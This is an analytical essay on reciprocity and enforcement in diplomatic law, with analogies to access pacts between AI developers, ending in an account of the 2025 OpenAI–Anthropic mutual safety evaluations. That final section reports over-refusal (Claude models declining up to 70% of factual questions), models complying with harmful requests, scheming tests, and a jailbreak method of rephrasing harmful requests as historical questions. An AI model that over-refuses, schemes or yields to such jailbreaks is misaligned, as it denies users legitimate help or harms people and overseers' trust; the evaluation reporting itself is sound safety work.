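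A state that expels diplomats should therefore expect to lose about as many of its own. Expulsion shows that the state is angry enough to accept that loss, but it is a poor way to leave the other side worse off than itself. Equal numbers also do not guarantee equal losses. Britain had chosen people it believed to be spies, and it had the larger mission. After the first exchange, Russia gave Britain a month to reduce its staff to the Russian level, on the grounds that "the British side has more than 50 more people", as quoted by The Peninsula. Both governments could claim reciprocity, one by matching the number of people expelled and the other by matching the number who remained.

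Goldsmith and Posner's two-party theory predicts that outsiders will do little about a breach. In this case 27 other governments expelled Russian diplomats, though they could expect Russia to expel theirs in return. But May described the offence as an unlawful use of force and an affront to the ban on chemical weapons, neither of which is an abuse of diplomatic immunity. Most of these governments were also Britain's allies in NATO or the European Union and had their own quarrels with Russia. The episode is good evidence that allies can coordinate expulsions, but weaker evidence that they would do so over a breach of diplomatic law alone.

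The dispute also stayed within limits. May suspended planned high-level contacts but told Parliament that breaking off all dialogue was not in the national interest. The two sides punished each other with expulsions, closures and cancelled visits, and the diplomats went home unharmed.

### Why a host may not answer in kind

The court had explained the reasons for those limits in its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, whose seizure the Iranian government had endorsed. Iran did not appear before the court, but its foreign minister wrote letters accusing the United States of 25 years of interference and crimes in Iran. The judges found no proof of this before them, and said that even proof would not have justified Iran's conduct, because diplomatic law already provided a remedy for abuses by a mission. Iran could have expelled the people it suspected or broken off relations, but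 it had done neither.

The court called these rules a "self-contained régime". They set out what a host owes to a mission, anticipate that the mission may abuse these privileges, and specify how the host may respond. The court described these remedies as "entirely efficacious", since an expelled diplomat who stays soon loses immunity and so has a strong personal reason to leave. The host may not violate a diplomat's inviolability in response to abuse, even during an armed conflict. The only qualification the court mentioned was that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught committing an assault or other offence, to prevent that crime.

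Scholars have disagreed about whether a state may breach diplomatic law as a sanction. *Diplomatic law and unilateral remedies* cites Dembinski as apparently ruling out any such breach, and Murty as leaving some room for it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of this kind, settled the central point in Article 50(2)(b) of its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which requires a state taking countermeasures to respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents. That list does not include taxes or telephone lines, so it does not settle whether exchanges like those of 1986 are legal.

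Some host states have entered embassies anyway. In 1973 Pakistani police entered the Iraqi embassy in Islamabad and found 300 submachine guns, 40 grenades and 60,000 rounds of ammunition. Murty considered the raid lawful, but thought it would have been unlawful if the police had found no arms. That rule would do little to protect embassies, because a host would learn whether its search was legal only after carrying it out. In 1978 Egyptian police entered the Bulgarian embassy in Cairo, arrested a worker who had no immunity and seized some arms. Bulgaria expelled the Egyptian embassy's staff from Sofia, and Egypt then cut relations, which is the most severe lawful sanction and one it could have imposed without violating the embassy.

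The ban makes diplomacy milder than Tit for Tat. Governments may copy restrictions on diplomats' tax exemptions or beach access, but they may not answer the arrest of a diplomat by arresting one. Each lawful sanction sends people home, so as a quarrel escalates, each side has fewer people left to hurt. The process ends when nobody remains and the two states have no diplomatic relations. Retaliatory arrests would have no natural stopping point, because each detained diplomat would give the other government a grievance and a reason to seize somebody to exchange.

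But punishing breaches by ending access leaves a lot unpunished. The offender goes home to a government that may have ordered the crime. The sending state keeps whatever it gained from the abuse, and the most it can lose under diplomatic law is its mission. The threat of losing an embassy will not deter a government that values what it stands to gain more than the embassy.

Victims may also receive no compensation. Goodman describes the case of Halla Brown, a professor in Washington who became paraplegic in 1974 when an uninsured Panamanian diplomat ran a red light and hit her car. Her medical bills passed $300,000. Panama eventually paid her $10,000 as a gesture of goodwill, under heavy pressure, including a possible cut in American aid.

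### The shooting from the Libyan mission

The hardest test of these sanctions in Britain began on the morning of 17 April 1984, when somebody fired an automatic weapon from a first-floor window of the Libyan mission in St James's Square, London, during a peaceful demonstration outside. The shots hit twelve people, including a police constable, Yvonne Fletcher, who died soon afterwards. Police surrounded the building. Libyan soldiers then surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli, trapping 18 diplomats inside, according to a BBC account in the Macau Daily Times.

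Leon Brittan, the home secretary, described the negotiations to Parliament on 25 April (Hansard, 1984). Britain first asked Libya to order everyone out of the building and allow a search for weapons, and Libya refused. Britain then proposed to end relations by agreement. The occupants and the other Libyan diplomats would leave safely, British diplomats would leave Libya safely, and Britain would check that no weapons remained in the building. Colonel Gaddafi, Libya's leader, offered instead to send a Libyan commission of inquiry and to put any Libyan it implicated on trial in Libya. Britain rejected this and broke off relations on 22 April. It gave the Libyans in London until midnight on 29 April to leave, and set the same deadline for withdrawing its own staff from Tripoli. Both groups had left by 27 April.

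The threat to people abroad clearly influenced Britain, the injured party. Brittan agreed with an opposition speaker that it was "essential" to consider repercussions in Tripoli. Besides the embassy staff, up to 10,000 Britons lived in Libya, and Libya was already holding two of them without charge. Goodman adds that the Libyan press had threatened Britons there with "tenfold humiliation" if Britain humiliated Libyans.

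Denza writes that everyone inside left protected by immunity. But Denis Healey, speaking for the opposition in the debate on 1 May, said that 11 of the occupants had no immunity, and asked why the government had let them go without finding out whether they were involved. He believed the real reason was fear of reprisals against British citizens, and called this "an invitation to blackmail". Brittan had explained the decision differently, saying the police believed they could not get evidence that would stand up in court without the occupants' cooperation.

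Healey's suspicion is plausible, since the government let these people go before the police had searched the building. The government may really have lacked evidence at the time, but a search might have found some.

If so, the hostage mechanism in London restrained Britain rather than Libya, which had broken the rules. Libya had shown that it might mistreat the thousands of Britons within its reach, while Britain was unwilling to mistreat Libyans. In a dispute like this, mutual exposure gives more leverage to the government that cares less about the rules. Denza's account works best when both governments want to follow them.

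Milder sanctions had already failed to change Libya's behaviour. In 1980 the head of the mission publicly approved of killing Libyan dissidents in Britain, and Britain expelled him the next day. When British courts convicted four Libyans of poisoning a dissident's children, Libya expelled three British embassy staff. Howe pointed out that other states had put up with worse. The American embassy in Tripoli burned down in 1979, but the United States did not suspend relations until 1981, and France kept relations with Libya after its own embassy burned in 1980.

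Some people thought Britain should have gone in. The Spectator's *Notes* (1984) argued that inviolability had to have limits, because international law also recognises reprisals and self-defence. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that Britain could not have claimed self-defence in this case, and the government took the same view.

Britain toughened its policy within the existing rules. Howe announced that if Britain had good reason to believe a mission was responsible for unacceptable activities, it would now be ready to expel some of the mission's diplomats as an example, even without evidence against them individually. He also listed the powers to limit the size of missions and to reject premises that were not used for diplomacy. He was more cautious about diplomatic bags. Several members of Parliament wanted to scan them for guns, and the Convention does not say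 whether a host may do so. Howe replied that other states would inevitably reciprocate any change of practice, and that Britain had to consider the security of its own communications. In June the home secretary explained that Britain had always respected other states' bags "in order to protect our own diplomatic bags" (Hansard, 1984).

This is some of the best evidence for the reciprocity explanation. The government faced strong pressure at home to weaken a rule that had probably helped bring guns into the country, and it cited the danger to its own diplomatic bags as a reason for keeping the rule. Brittan also reminded Parliament that the Convention was part of British law under a 1964 act, so the same debates give some support to the domestic-law explanation of compliance.

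### Parking tickets before and after enforcement

Cases like London are rare, and each has its own politics. There are better statistics on a much smaller offence, not paying parking tickets. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) studies the unpaid tickets of diplomats posted to the United Nations in New York. Until late 2002 the police could ticket a diplomat's car, but nobody could make the diplomat pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million in fines.

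This was close to a natural experiment, because officials from 149 countries did similar jobs in the same crowded part of Manhattan and none faced enforcement. Differences in how they parked therefore had to come mainly from something other than fear of punishment in New York. In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The table gives unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for some missions.

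| Mission | Diplomats in 1998 | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Russia | 86 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 52 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Before enforcement began, diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left many more tickets unpaid. In the main statistical model, a country with Norway's corruption score has about 80% fewer violations than one with Nigeria's. Kuwait, the worst offender, does not rate as especially corrupt, but excluding it hardly changes the result. The norms diplomats bring from home can evidently keep some of them honest even when the host country has no way to punish them.

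Those norms weakened over time. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was largest among those from less corrupt countries, though they started from a very low base. Fisman and Miguel think the diplomats were learning what they could get away with.

After the city began removing plates, unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The estimated fall is still over 96% when paid tickets are included, so diplomats were committing fewer violations, not just paying more of their tickets. Some of the decline came earlier, after the attacks of September 2001, but the drop was much sharper when enforcement began. The city had made the threat credible by first removing plates from the cars of 30 countries. It had also gained the power to have unpaid fines plus a penalty deducted from American aid to the diplomat's country, but never needed to use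 it.

The study is not a test of mutual hostages, because parking illegally is a diplomat's private choice and puts little at risk for the government at home. According to a former city commissioner, missions rarely if ever punished their staff for parking tickets, even in the worst cases. Threats between governments had hardly affected the people who parked the cars, whereas losing a license plate affected them directly.

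Parking rules were also unusually easy to enforce. The police could see each illegally parked car, and diplomats gained little by leaving it there. The old arrangement had lacked only a penalty, and a modest one was enough once it was nearly certain. When a weapon is smuggled in a sealed bag, detecting the breach is harder than punishing it, so a heavier penalty would help less.

### Goodman's case for harsher retaliation

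Goodman argued in 1989 that the lawful sanctions were too weak. A host state could expel the offender, ask the sending state to waive immunity, or do nothing. Expulsion left the victim without a remedy, and other diplomats knew they faced nothing worse. Sending states seldom agreed to a waiver. Changing the treaty would have required the agreement of 141 countries and put American diplomats at risk.

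He proposed that the United States pay victims limited compensation from a public fund and ask the offender's government to repay it. If that government refused, the United States should retaliate. It could expel foreign diplomats more readily, refuse more often to waive its own diplomats' immunity, or stop discouraging them from abusing that immunity abroad. He did not want American diplomats encouraged to commit crimes, but he suggested, for example, that the State Department stop disciplining those who ran up parking fines until foreign governments noticed and ordered their own diplomats to behave.

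The first two measures are lawful, and the parking study supports his complaint that diplomats will abuse a privilege if nobody enforces its limits. The third is much harder to defend. It would repeat the original wrong, which the ban on reprisals is meant to prevent in more serious cases, and it would harm residents of foreign cities who had done nothing wrong. Goodman thought the United States had already sent such a message by refusing to waive immunity for one of its own people, a lay preacher accused of a serious sexual offence against a six-year-old girl in Britain. But he inferred that motive, and he did not show that any government had behaved better as a result.

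Howe's remarks about diplomatic bags suggest a further objection. A government that relaxes a rule to punish one offender should expect other governments to relax it too, including towards people it wants to protect. New York also got its 98% fall without any misconduct by American diplomats. It took a privilege away from the people who were abusing it, as the International Court of Justice had said a host should.

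One of Goodman's own cases supports this. In 1982 a junior North Korean official assaulted a woman in a New York park and then hid in his country's mission for ten months. North Korea waived the official's immunity after the State Department threatened to expel a senior diplomat for sheltering him. The threat was lawful, and it worked because the mission wanted to keep that diplomat.

Goodman also reports that reciprocity sometimes protected abuse. Under an agreement with the State Department, Soviet diplomats could ignore parking restrictions near their embassy in Washington, and American diplomats could do the same in Moscow. Both governments gained, while Washington's police kept writing tickets that the city could not collect. Two AI developers in an access pact could similarly agree to overlook it when the other provides a weakened model for testing or grants access late. Neither would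 have a reason to complain, and the public would lose the protection the tests were supposed to provide.

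## The Iran hostage crisis: why the threat of reciprocity failed

In November 1979 Iran's revolutionary leaders cared more about other aims than about keeping an embassy in Washington. They allowed militants to hold American diplomats for 444 days, even though American police could have arrested the Iranian embassy's staff during the first five months. The breach was public, so weak detection does not explain why the threat of retaliation failed to prevent it.

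### From the seizure to the break in relations

The United States had backed Iran's monarch, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, until a revolution drove him out in early 1979. The fullest official account of what followed is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980). The new authorities at first protected the American embassy in Tehran. An armed group seized it on 14 February and took some 70 people prisoner, but a deputy prime minister, Ebrahim Yazdi, arrived a little over an hour later with Revolutionary Guards and returned it to the Americans. The prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, sent a letter of regret and offered to pay for the damage.

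In October the United States decided to admit the Shah for medical treatment. American officials expected trouble in Tehran and asked Iran to guarantee the embassy's safety. Yazdi, by then foreign minister, promised protection on 21 October and again the next day, when the Shah arrived. On 1 November about 5,000 demonstrators marched past the embassy, and the police kept them out.

Three days later, on 4 November, the police did nothing when several hundred armed people broke away from a demonstration at about 10.30 in the morning and overran the compound. The attackers called themselves followers of the policy of the Imam, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who had led the revolution. The attack took more than three hours. The embassy repeatedly telephoned the foreign ministry for help, and the senior American diplomat, who was at the ministry, pleaded in person. When Revolutionary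 Guards finally came, they said their task was to protect "both the hostages and the students". The attackers tied up and blindfolded some of the hostages and paraded them before crowds.

Yazdi announced the next day that the students had the government's support, and Bazargan resigned. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the Shah and his property. He exempted women and black hostages who had not spied, and the militants released 13 people.

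The United States responded in steps. On 10 November it began deportation proceedings against Iranian students who had broken the terms of their visas, and two days later it stopped buying Iranian oil. On 14 November President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets in American banks and their foreign branches because he believed Iran was about to withdraw them. In December he ordered Iran to reduce its diplomatic staff. On 7 April 1980 the United States broke off relations, sent the remaining Iranian diplomats home and banned exports to Iran. Later that month Carter sent soldiers to rescue the hostages, but equipment failed and two aircraft collided during the withdrawal, killing eight servicemen.

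Carter did not imprison Iranian diplomats, as the hostage theory of diplomacy implies he would, though he had used almost every other kind of pressure.

### Failure to protect, then adoption

The ICJ divided the episode into two stages and held Iran responsible on different grounds in each. In the first, the attackers were private persons. Khomeini had urged students on 1 November to expand their attacks on the United States, but the judges thought this too general to count as an order to take the embassy. His congratulations on the evening of the attack did not change that.

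Iran had still broken its promise to protect the mission against intruders. The court found that the authorities knew their duty, knew the embassy needed help and had the means to provide it. It relied heavily on the fact that the same authorities had rescued the embassy in February and guarded it on 1 November, and concluded that their failure on 4 November was more than negligence or a shortage of police.

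The second stage began when Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it. That decision turned the militants into agents of the state, and Iran became responsible for everything they did to the hostages. The judges considered these later breaches even more serious than the failure to prevent the attack. Iran was now using the diplomats to force concessions from the United States.

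The distinction would matter in an access pact too. If a tester secretly keeps a rival's outputs, the tester's employer may be at fault only for poor supervision. If managers find out and use the outputs to train a model, the company has adopted the breach as its own. A partner that treats both cases alike gives managers who discover a breach no reason to report it and delete the data.

### Five explanations for the breach

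The cooperation condition compares the gain from a breach, T−R, with the expected future loss, qδ(R−P)/(1−δ). Everyone could see this breach, so q was 1. With the earlier illustrative payoffs and δ at 0.9, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 18. The table shows how much any one term would have to change, with the others fixed, before the gain exceeded the loss.

| Term | Starting value | A breach pays when it is |
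|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise (T−R) | 2 | above 18 |
| Benefit of the relationship per round (R−P) | 2 | below about 0.22 |
| Ending risk per round (h) | 0 | above about 44% |

Nobody can measure these quantities for Iran in 1979, but each of the usual explanations for the crisis involves a change in at least one of them. The historical evidence supports some of these explanations better than others.

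**The leadership gained at home**, which raised T. Bazargan had wanted working relations with Washington, and the seizure brought down his government. A month later Iranians approved a constitution that gave supreme authority to a religious jurist, and Khomeini took that position. The militants also had the embassy's files. They and the government-controlled media published papers said to come from those files, and prosecutors used embassy documents against Bazargan's former deputy Abbas Amir-Entezam, who spent many years in prison.

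The timing fits this explanation well, though Khomeini was already the most powerful man in the country and might have won the vote without a crisis. The explanation also helps show why the crisis lasted, since each month of confrontation benefited Khomeini by making it harder for a rival politician to argue for compromise. By the autumn of 1980 his allies controlled parliament and the prime minister's office, so they had less to gain from holding the Americans.

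**Iran's government put little value on relations with Washington.** A threat to end a relationship is weak against a government that would lose little if it ended (a small R−P). Khomeini forbade officials to meet Carter's envoys, and Iran's foreign minister rejected the court's first order the day after the judges issued it.

The best evidence comes from how Iran treated other missions. A group invaded the British embassy on 5 November but occupied it only briefly. The next day Khomeini ordered militants to leave an Iraqi consulate, and they left. On 1 January 1980 the authorities protected the Soviet embassy from a large mob. Iran's leaders evidently still cared about protecting embassies and could do it when they chose. They made an exception for the United States, which is what Goldsmith and Posner's theory of separate two-party bargains predicts. That exception is harder to explain by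 habit or respect for law.

But relations with the United States were worth a great deal to Iran as a country. Its armed forces depended on American spare parts, and it kept billions of dollars in American banks. Much of that money was still there ten days after the seizure, when Carter froze it. A government that had deliberately chosen to give up the relationship would probably have moved its money first. Khomeini may have cared little about these losses, or he may not have foreseen them.

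**Authority was divided.** The cooperation condition treats each side as a single player, but Iran had at least two. Bazargan's ministers promised to protect the embassy, but Khomeini could decide whether that promise was kept. Bazargan's ending risk was very high. He was out of office within about a day of the attack, so future relations with Washington could hardly influence what his government did. The change of regime made no legal difference. *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (2021), a published summary of the ICJ case, states that treaties bind a revolutionary government even if its predecessor made them.

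Khomeini could have ended the occupation in its first week, with some political harm to himself, but he chose not to. The militants released 13 hostages on his instructions, and those occupying the Iraqi consulate obeyed him within a day. Divided authority can help explain the confusion of the first day, and it made negotiation harder. But Khomeini's refusals also show how much power he had. In February and April 1980 he said that the hostages must wait for a parliament that had not yet assembled, and he refused to let the government take custody of them from the militants.

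Companies can have the same problem. A head of safety may sincerely promise a rival six weeks of testing, but a chief executive who never agreed to it can close the rival's accounts before a launch. The rival would be wise to get the promise from whoever can overrule the head of safety.

**Iran saw the embassy as a base for American intervention.** In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency had helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the Shah had returned from a brief exile. When the Shah entered the United States in 1979, many Iranians expected a repeat. Khomeini called the embassy "a lair of espionage and plotting". On this view R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, was very low for Iran, because cooperating meant protecting people who might be organising the next coup. If R was below P, the payoff when both sides defect, Iran was in deadlock, and the prospect of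 losing its own embassy could not deter it. Iran's leaders could also see the seizure as an overdue response to an earlier American breach.

The grievance had a real basis, and the CIA has since released documents acknowledging its part in the 1953 coup. But the memory of the coup was just as strong in February 1979, when the government rescued the embassy. The Shah's arrival in the United States was new and explains much of the anger in November, but it does not explain why Iran kept the diplomats, whom it held for almost six months after he died in July 1980. A government that feared spies in an embassy would want them out of the country, and Iran had not expelled any before the attack.

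**The United States would not retaliate in kind.** Because reprisals against diplomats are banned, Iran could expect its own people to come home safely, and they did. P was therefore higher for Iran than if the United States had been willing to take Iranians hostage.

There is little reason to think that arresting Iranian diplomats would have worked. Khomeini had already accepted the loss of oil sales and access to billions of dollars, so it is hard to see why detaining some embassy staff would have moved him more. Militants and officials were threatening to put hostages on trial, and an American prosecution of Iranian diplomats would have given them an excuse to do it. The United States would also have lost its strongest argument abroad, that only Iran had broken the rules. Like Britain during the 1984 London embassy crisis with Libya, the United States had less freedom to make threats because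 it cared more than the other government about the safety of its people.

The evidence is strongest for a combination of high political gain and the low value Khomeini personally placed on relations with Washington. The combination also requires a smaller change in each factor than the table requires when only one changes. For example, if T−R rises from 2 to 6 and R−P falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain of 6 exceeds the future loss of 4.5, although neither change would be enough alone.

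### How the hostages came home

The two governments settled the crisis in January 1981 through Algerian mediation. The United States promised not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, lifted its trade sanctions and agreed to return Iranian assets. Both sides sent most of their outstanding commercial claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. The United States also dropped its case at the International Court of Justice and barred the hostages from suing Iran. The last 52 hostages left Tehran on 20 January, minutes after Ronald Reagan succeeded Carter as president.

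The court had the clearest rules but the least power to enforce them. In December 1979 it ordered Iran to free the hostages while the case was pending, and Iran ignored the order. In May 1980 it held by thirteen votes to two that Iran had violated its obligations, and it voted unanimously that Iran must release everyone immediately. Iran held the hostages for eight more months. Denza believes the judgment greatly helped the United States to keep international support and secure the release. The claim about international support is easy to accept. Washington could show other governments that even the Soviet and Syrian judges, who dissented on Iran's liability, had voted for the hostages' release, and it forwarded the judgment to the Security Council in its *Letter dated 9 June 1980 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 1980). The claim about the release is much harder to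 support, because it is difficult to find any decision in Tehran that the judgment changed.

The court also criticised the American rescue attempt, which took place while the judges were preparing their decision. They said such an operation was liable to undermine respect for the judicial process, but did not rule on whether it was legal.

The Security Council called for the hostages' release twice in December 1979. The United Nations secretary-general then went to Tehran and later set up a fact-finding commission, but neither effort freed anyone. When the United States proposed economic sanctions in January 1980, the council voted ten to two in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed them. The Soviet government defended the rule protecting diplomats in words but would not let the council punish Iran for breaking it. The European Community adopted limited trade sanctions in May. Diffuse reciprocity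 thus isolated Iran diplomatically but did little to penalise it.

Frozen assets did more, because they gave the United States something to trade. At the start of the crisis Iran wanted the Shah, whom Carter would not surrender, but both governments could accept a deal over the money. American banks and the Federal Reserve moved almost $8 billion of Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. Much of it went to repay Iran's bank loans or cover disputed debts, and Iran received less than $3 billion immediately.

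Still, the freeze had been in place for 14 months before it produced a deal, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Other things changed in that time. The Shah's death removed Iran's most difficult demand. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Iran suddenly needed far more money and military supplies. Parliament, which had now met, approved terms in early November. Carter then lost the election, and Iran had to choose between finishing the deal with him and starting again with Reagan. In terms of the cooperation condition, Iran's leaders were gaining less at home from the crisis just as the war made hostility with the United States more harmful to them.

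Algeria carried messages between two governments that would not negotiate directly, and it issued the agreement as its own declarations, which each side then accepted. Whichever side acted first, by freeing the hostages or releasing the money, risked getting nothing in return. The Bank of England account let both steps happen together, since Iran's share became available only when Algeria certified that the hostages had left. Algeria made a deal possible once both governments wanted one, but it had no power to force a settlement and could not have made them want one in December 1979.

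Iran was punished, but the punishment was poorly matched to the wrong. Iran lost months of trade with the United States, and more than four decades later the two countries still had no diplomatic relations. The court had ruled that Iran owed the United States reparation, but the settlement waived it. In 2015 Congress authorised compensation of up to $10,000 for each day of captivity, from a fund that Iran did not pay into.

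### Beijing in 1967 and Quito in 2024

A host may also allow an attack and later disown it. In the summer of 1967, during China's Cultural Revolution, the colonial government in Hong Kong arrested pro-Communist journalists and closed their newspapers. China gave Britain 48 hours to reverse these measures. When the deadline passed on 22 August, a crowd of Red Guards burned the British mission in Beijing and beat some of its staff. Mao Zedong had encouraged these young radicals to attack established authority. Chinese soldiers eventually helped the British to safety.

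Authority in Beijing was at least as divided as in Tehran. Radicals had taken over much of the foreign ministry that month, and Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, regained control soon after the fire. Britain came closer to responding in kind than the United States did in 1979. It required Chinese officials to get permission before leaving Britain, and China imposed a similar rule on British staff, but neither government broke off relations.

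China never made the attack official policy the way Iran did. In 1971 Zhou told a British diplomat that his government had not approved of it, and China paid to rebuild the mission. The two countries exchanged ambassadors in 1972, and China joined the Vienna Convention in 1975. By then China had become much more interested in relations with the West, which may explain the recovery better than any British sanction does.

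On 5 April 2024 Ecuador's own police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice-president convicted of corruption, to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Ecuador had used a lawful sanction the day before, when it declared Mexico's ambassador persona non grata. It objected that Mexico was misusing the embassy. According to CEBRI's *International Court of Justice denies provisional measures in Mexico v Ecuador*, Ecuador later accused Mexico in its own suit of having sheltered Glas there since December 2023. Even if Mexico did misuse the embassy, the court's 1980 ruling against Iran would seem to mean that this did not justify sending in the police.

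Mexico broke off relations and withdrew its diplomats. Reuters' *Mexico takes Ecuador to World Court over embassy raid* (2024) reported that within a week Mexico had sued Ecuador and called for its suspension from the United Nations until it apologised. Other governments responded unusually firmly. Nicaragua broke off relations with Ecuador, Venezuela closed its embassy in Quito, and only Ecuador voted against a resolution in the Organization of American States condemning the raid. But most governments in the region did no more than condemn it. Nicaragua and Venezuela were on poor terms with Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, so they gave up less than a close partner would have.

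Noboa had a domestic audience too. Sixteen days after the raid, Ecuadorians voted on a package of tougher security measures and approved most of it. Nobody has established that the raid won votes, but a president campaigning against crime had an obvious reason to want Glas in prison. The drawbacks emerged more slowly. In June 2026 Noboa said he would like to restore relations, mentioning the many Mexican companies that invest in Ecuador (Xinhua's *Ecuadorian president seeks to restore diplomatic ties with Mexico* (2026)). Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, replied in July that Ecuador must first make amends, and she included Glas's legal situation in that condition (NVI Noticias' *Reanudar relaciones con Ecuador requiere un desagravio* (2026)). Ecuador's loss has therefore lasted more than two years, but Noboa evidently did not consider it large enough to forgo the raid.

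The litigation has been slower still. In May 2024 the court declined to order immediate protection for Mexico's empty embassy because Ecuador had already promised it and the judges saw no urgency (Corder, *Top UN court declines to issue preliminary orders in Mexico-Ecuador dispute*). The court then set deadlines of 22 April 2025 for Mexico's main written argument and 22 January 2026 for Ecuador's answer (ICJ, 2024). In July 2026 Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that a further stage would follow in August and that the two governments had no channel of communication (Aristegui Noticias, *México exige desagravio de Ecuador tras ruptura diplomática*). Mexico's suit and Ecuador's were both pending then, and Mexico's was still open in early November, when El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026) reviewed it. A developer that lost test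 access shortly before a rival's launch could not wait that long for a ruling.

### Whether the rule survived

All three hosts broke the rule, but none persuaded other states to abandon it. China paid for the damage. Ecuador defended its raid as a response to Mexican misconduct, and within weeks promised the court that it would protect the same building. Iran never argued that embassies in general deserved no protection. Khomeini claimed in his decree that these Americans had forfeited "international diplomatic respect" by plotting, and his government kept guarding other missions.

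Iran's later record is mixed. Crowds stormed the British embassy in Tehran in 2011 and the Saudi embassy in 2016. Britain closed Iran's embassy in London after the first attack, and Saudi Arabia broke off relations after the second. Iranian authorities had again failed to protect a mission, but this time they expressed regret or condemned the attackers, and they took no diplomats hostage. This is some evidence that Iran's leaders had come to think endorsing such an attack would do them too much harm. They may also have had much less to gain than in 1979, when the revolution's factions were competing for control of a new state.

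Diplomatic immunity could survive the crisis even though it failed the hostages, because one violation in Tehran did not make it sensible for governments that still wanted to exchange embassies to arrest ambassadors in Paris or Tokyo. If one of two AI developers broke a new access pact, they would not have thousands of other working pacts as evidence that the practice was still worth keeping.

We also cannot estimate how often reciprocity works from these cases, because they are all failures. Governments that consider storming an embassy and decide against it seldom announce it, so counting famous breaches makes the threat of retaliation look weaker than it is.

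Near misses are more useful but hard to interpret. On 1 January 1980, a mob attacked the Soviet embassy in Tehran, days after Soviet troops had invaded neighbouring Afghanistan. Iran's leaders had been denouncing Moscow as well as Washington, but they protected the embassy. They may have been thinking of Iran's diplomats in Moscow, or of the Soviet army on their northern border.

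## Mutual testing between AI developers, 2025 to 2026

The public record of AI developers testing each other's models begins in the summer of 2025 and mostly concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies completed one exchange of tests, but had a dispute over a different kind of access before they published the results. In 2026 they negotiated over a binding agreement but reportedly never concluded it.

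### The pilot of summer 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the assessments as simultaneous. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

All six models were already on sale. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude through the public API, as a customer would. The main privilege was that each host relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The pilot therefore involved little of the access that a developer can give a rival.

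The pilot was fairly safe for both sides. A tester who wanted Claude's answers for distillation could already buy them, so the pilot added little to the gain from cheating (T−R). Publishing on the same day also helped, because neither company had to release its results first and trust the other to follow. In 1981, when far more was at stake, Algeria's bank account in London solved a similar problem for the United States and Iran.

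### What a rival's tests added

OpenAI's most useful findings for Anthropic concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to provide forbidden content. OpenAI asked the models 60 questions on forbidden subjects, each in about 20 versions, for example in another language or with misleading instructions added. The Claude models resisted many older tricks but were most vulnerable to requests rephrased as questions about the past. When a request for ways to promote racism became a question about which tactics had worked historically, both Claude models answered, adding disclaimers, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. The Claude models also failed on a few undisguised harmful requests.

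The automatic scores put the Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini on this test, and a less scrupulous competitor could have published those scores without checking them. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. It often marked a response as harmful when the model had declined by steering the request somewhere safer, and it made more of these errors with the Claude models.

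Another set of tests measured how often models invent facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, but thought so many refusals made them less useful. It also found that their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined fewer questions but invented facts more often in a setting that restricted tools such as web browsing.

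Models that reason before answering usually did better on OpenAI's safety tests, but in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on. Sonnet 4 without reasoning also beat Opus 4 with reasoning in a test where the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and refuse to give away the answer.

Anthropic's tests found different problems in OpenAI's models. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs as one example.

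OpenAI acknowledged that these findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. It credited Anthropic with adding scenarios outside its usual range, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and a category called "Spirituality & Gratitude". VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation of why a rival's tests help, which is that there are too many ways to design these scenarios for any single team to explore them all.

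Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI said that each side knew its own models much better than its rival's, and that differences in access made a fair comparison difficult. One of OpenAI's tests checked whether models obey a developer's instructions over a user's. It reused prompts that human red-teamers had written while attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, but that shows only that it lacked some of the weaknesses OpenAI had found in its own products. Anthropic used artificial scenarios and had Claude grade the answers, and it conceded that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

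The results were also published three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5, so its customers were learning about flaws in the previous generation of models.

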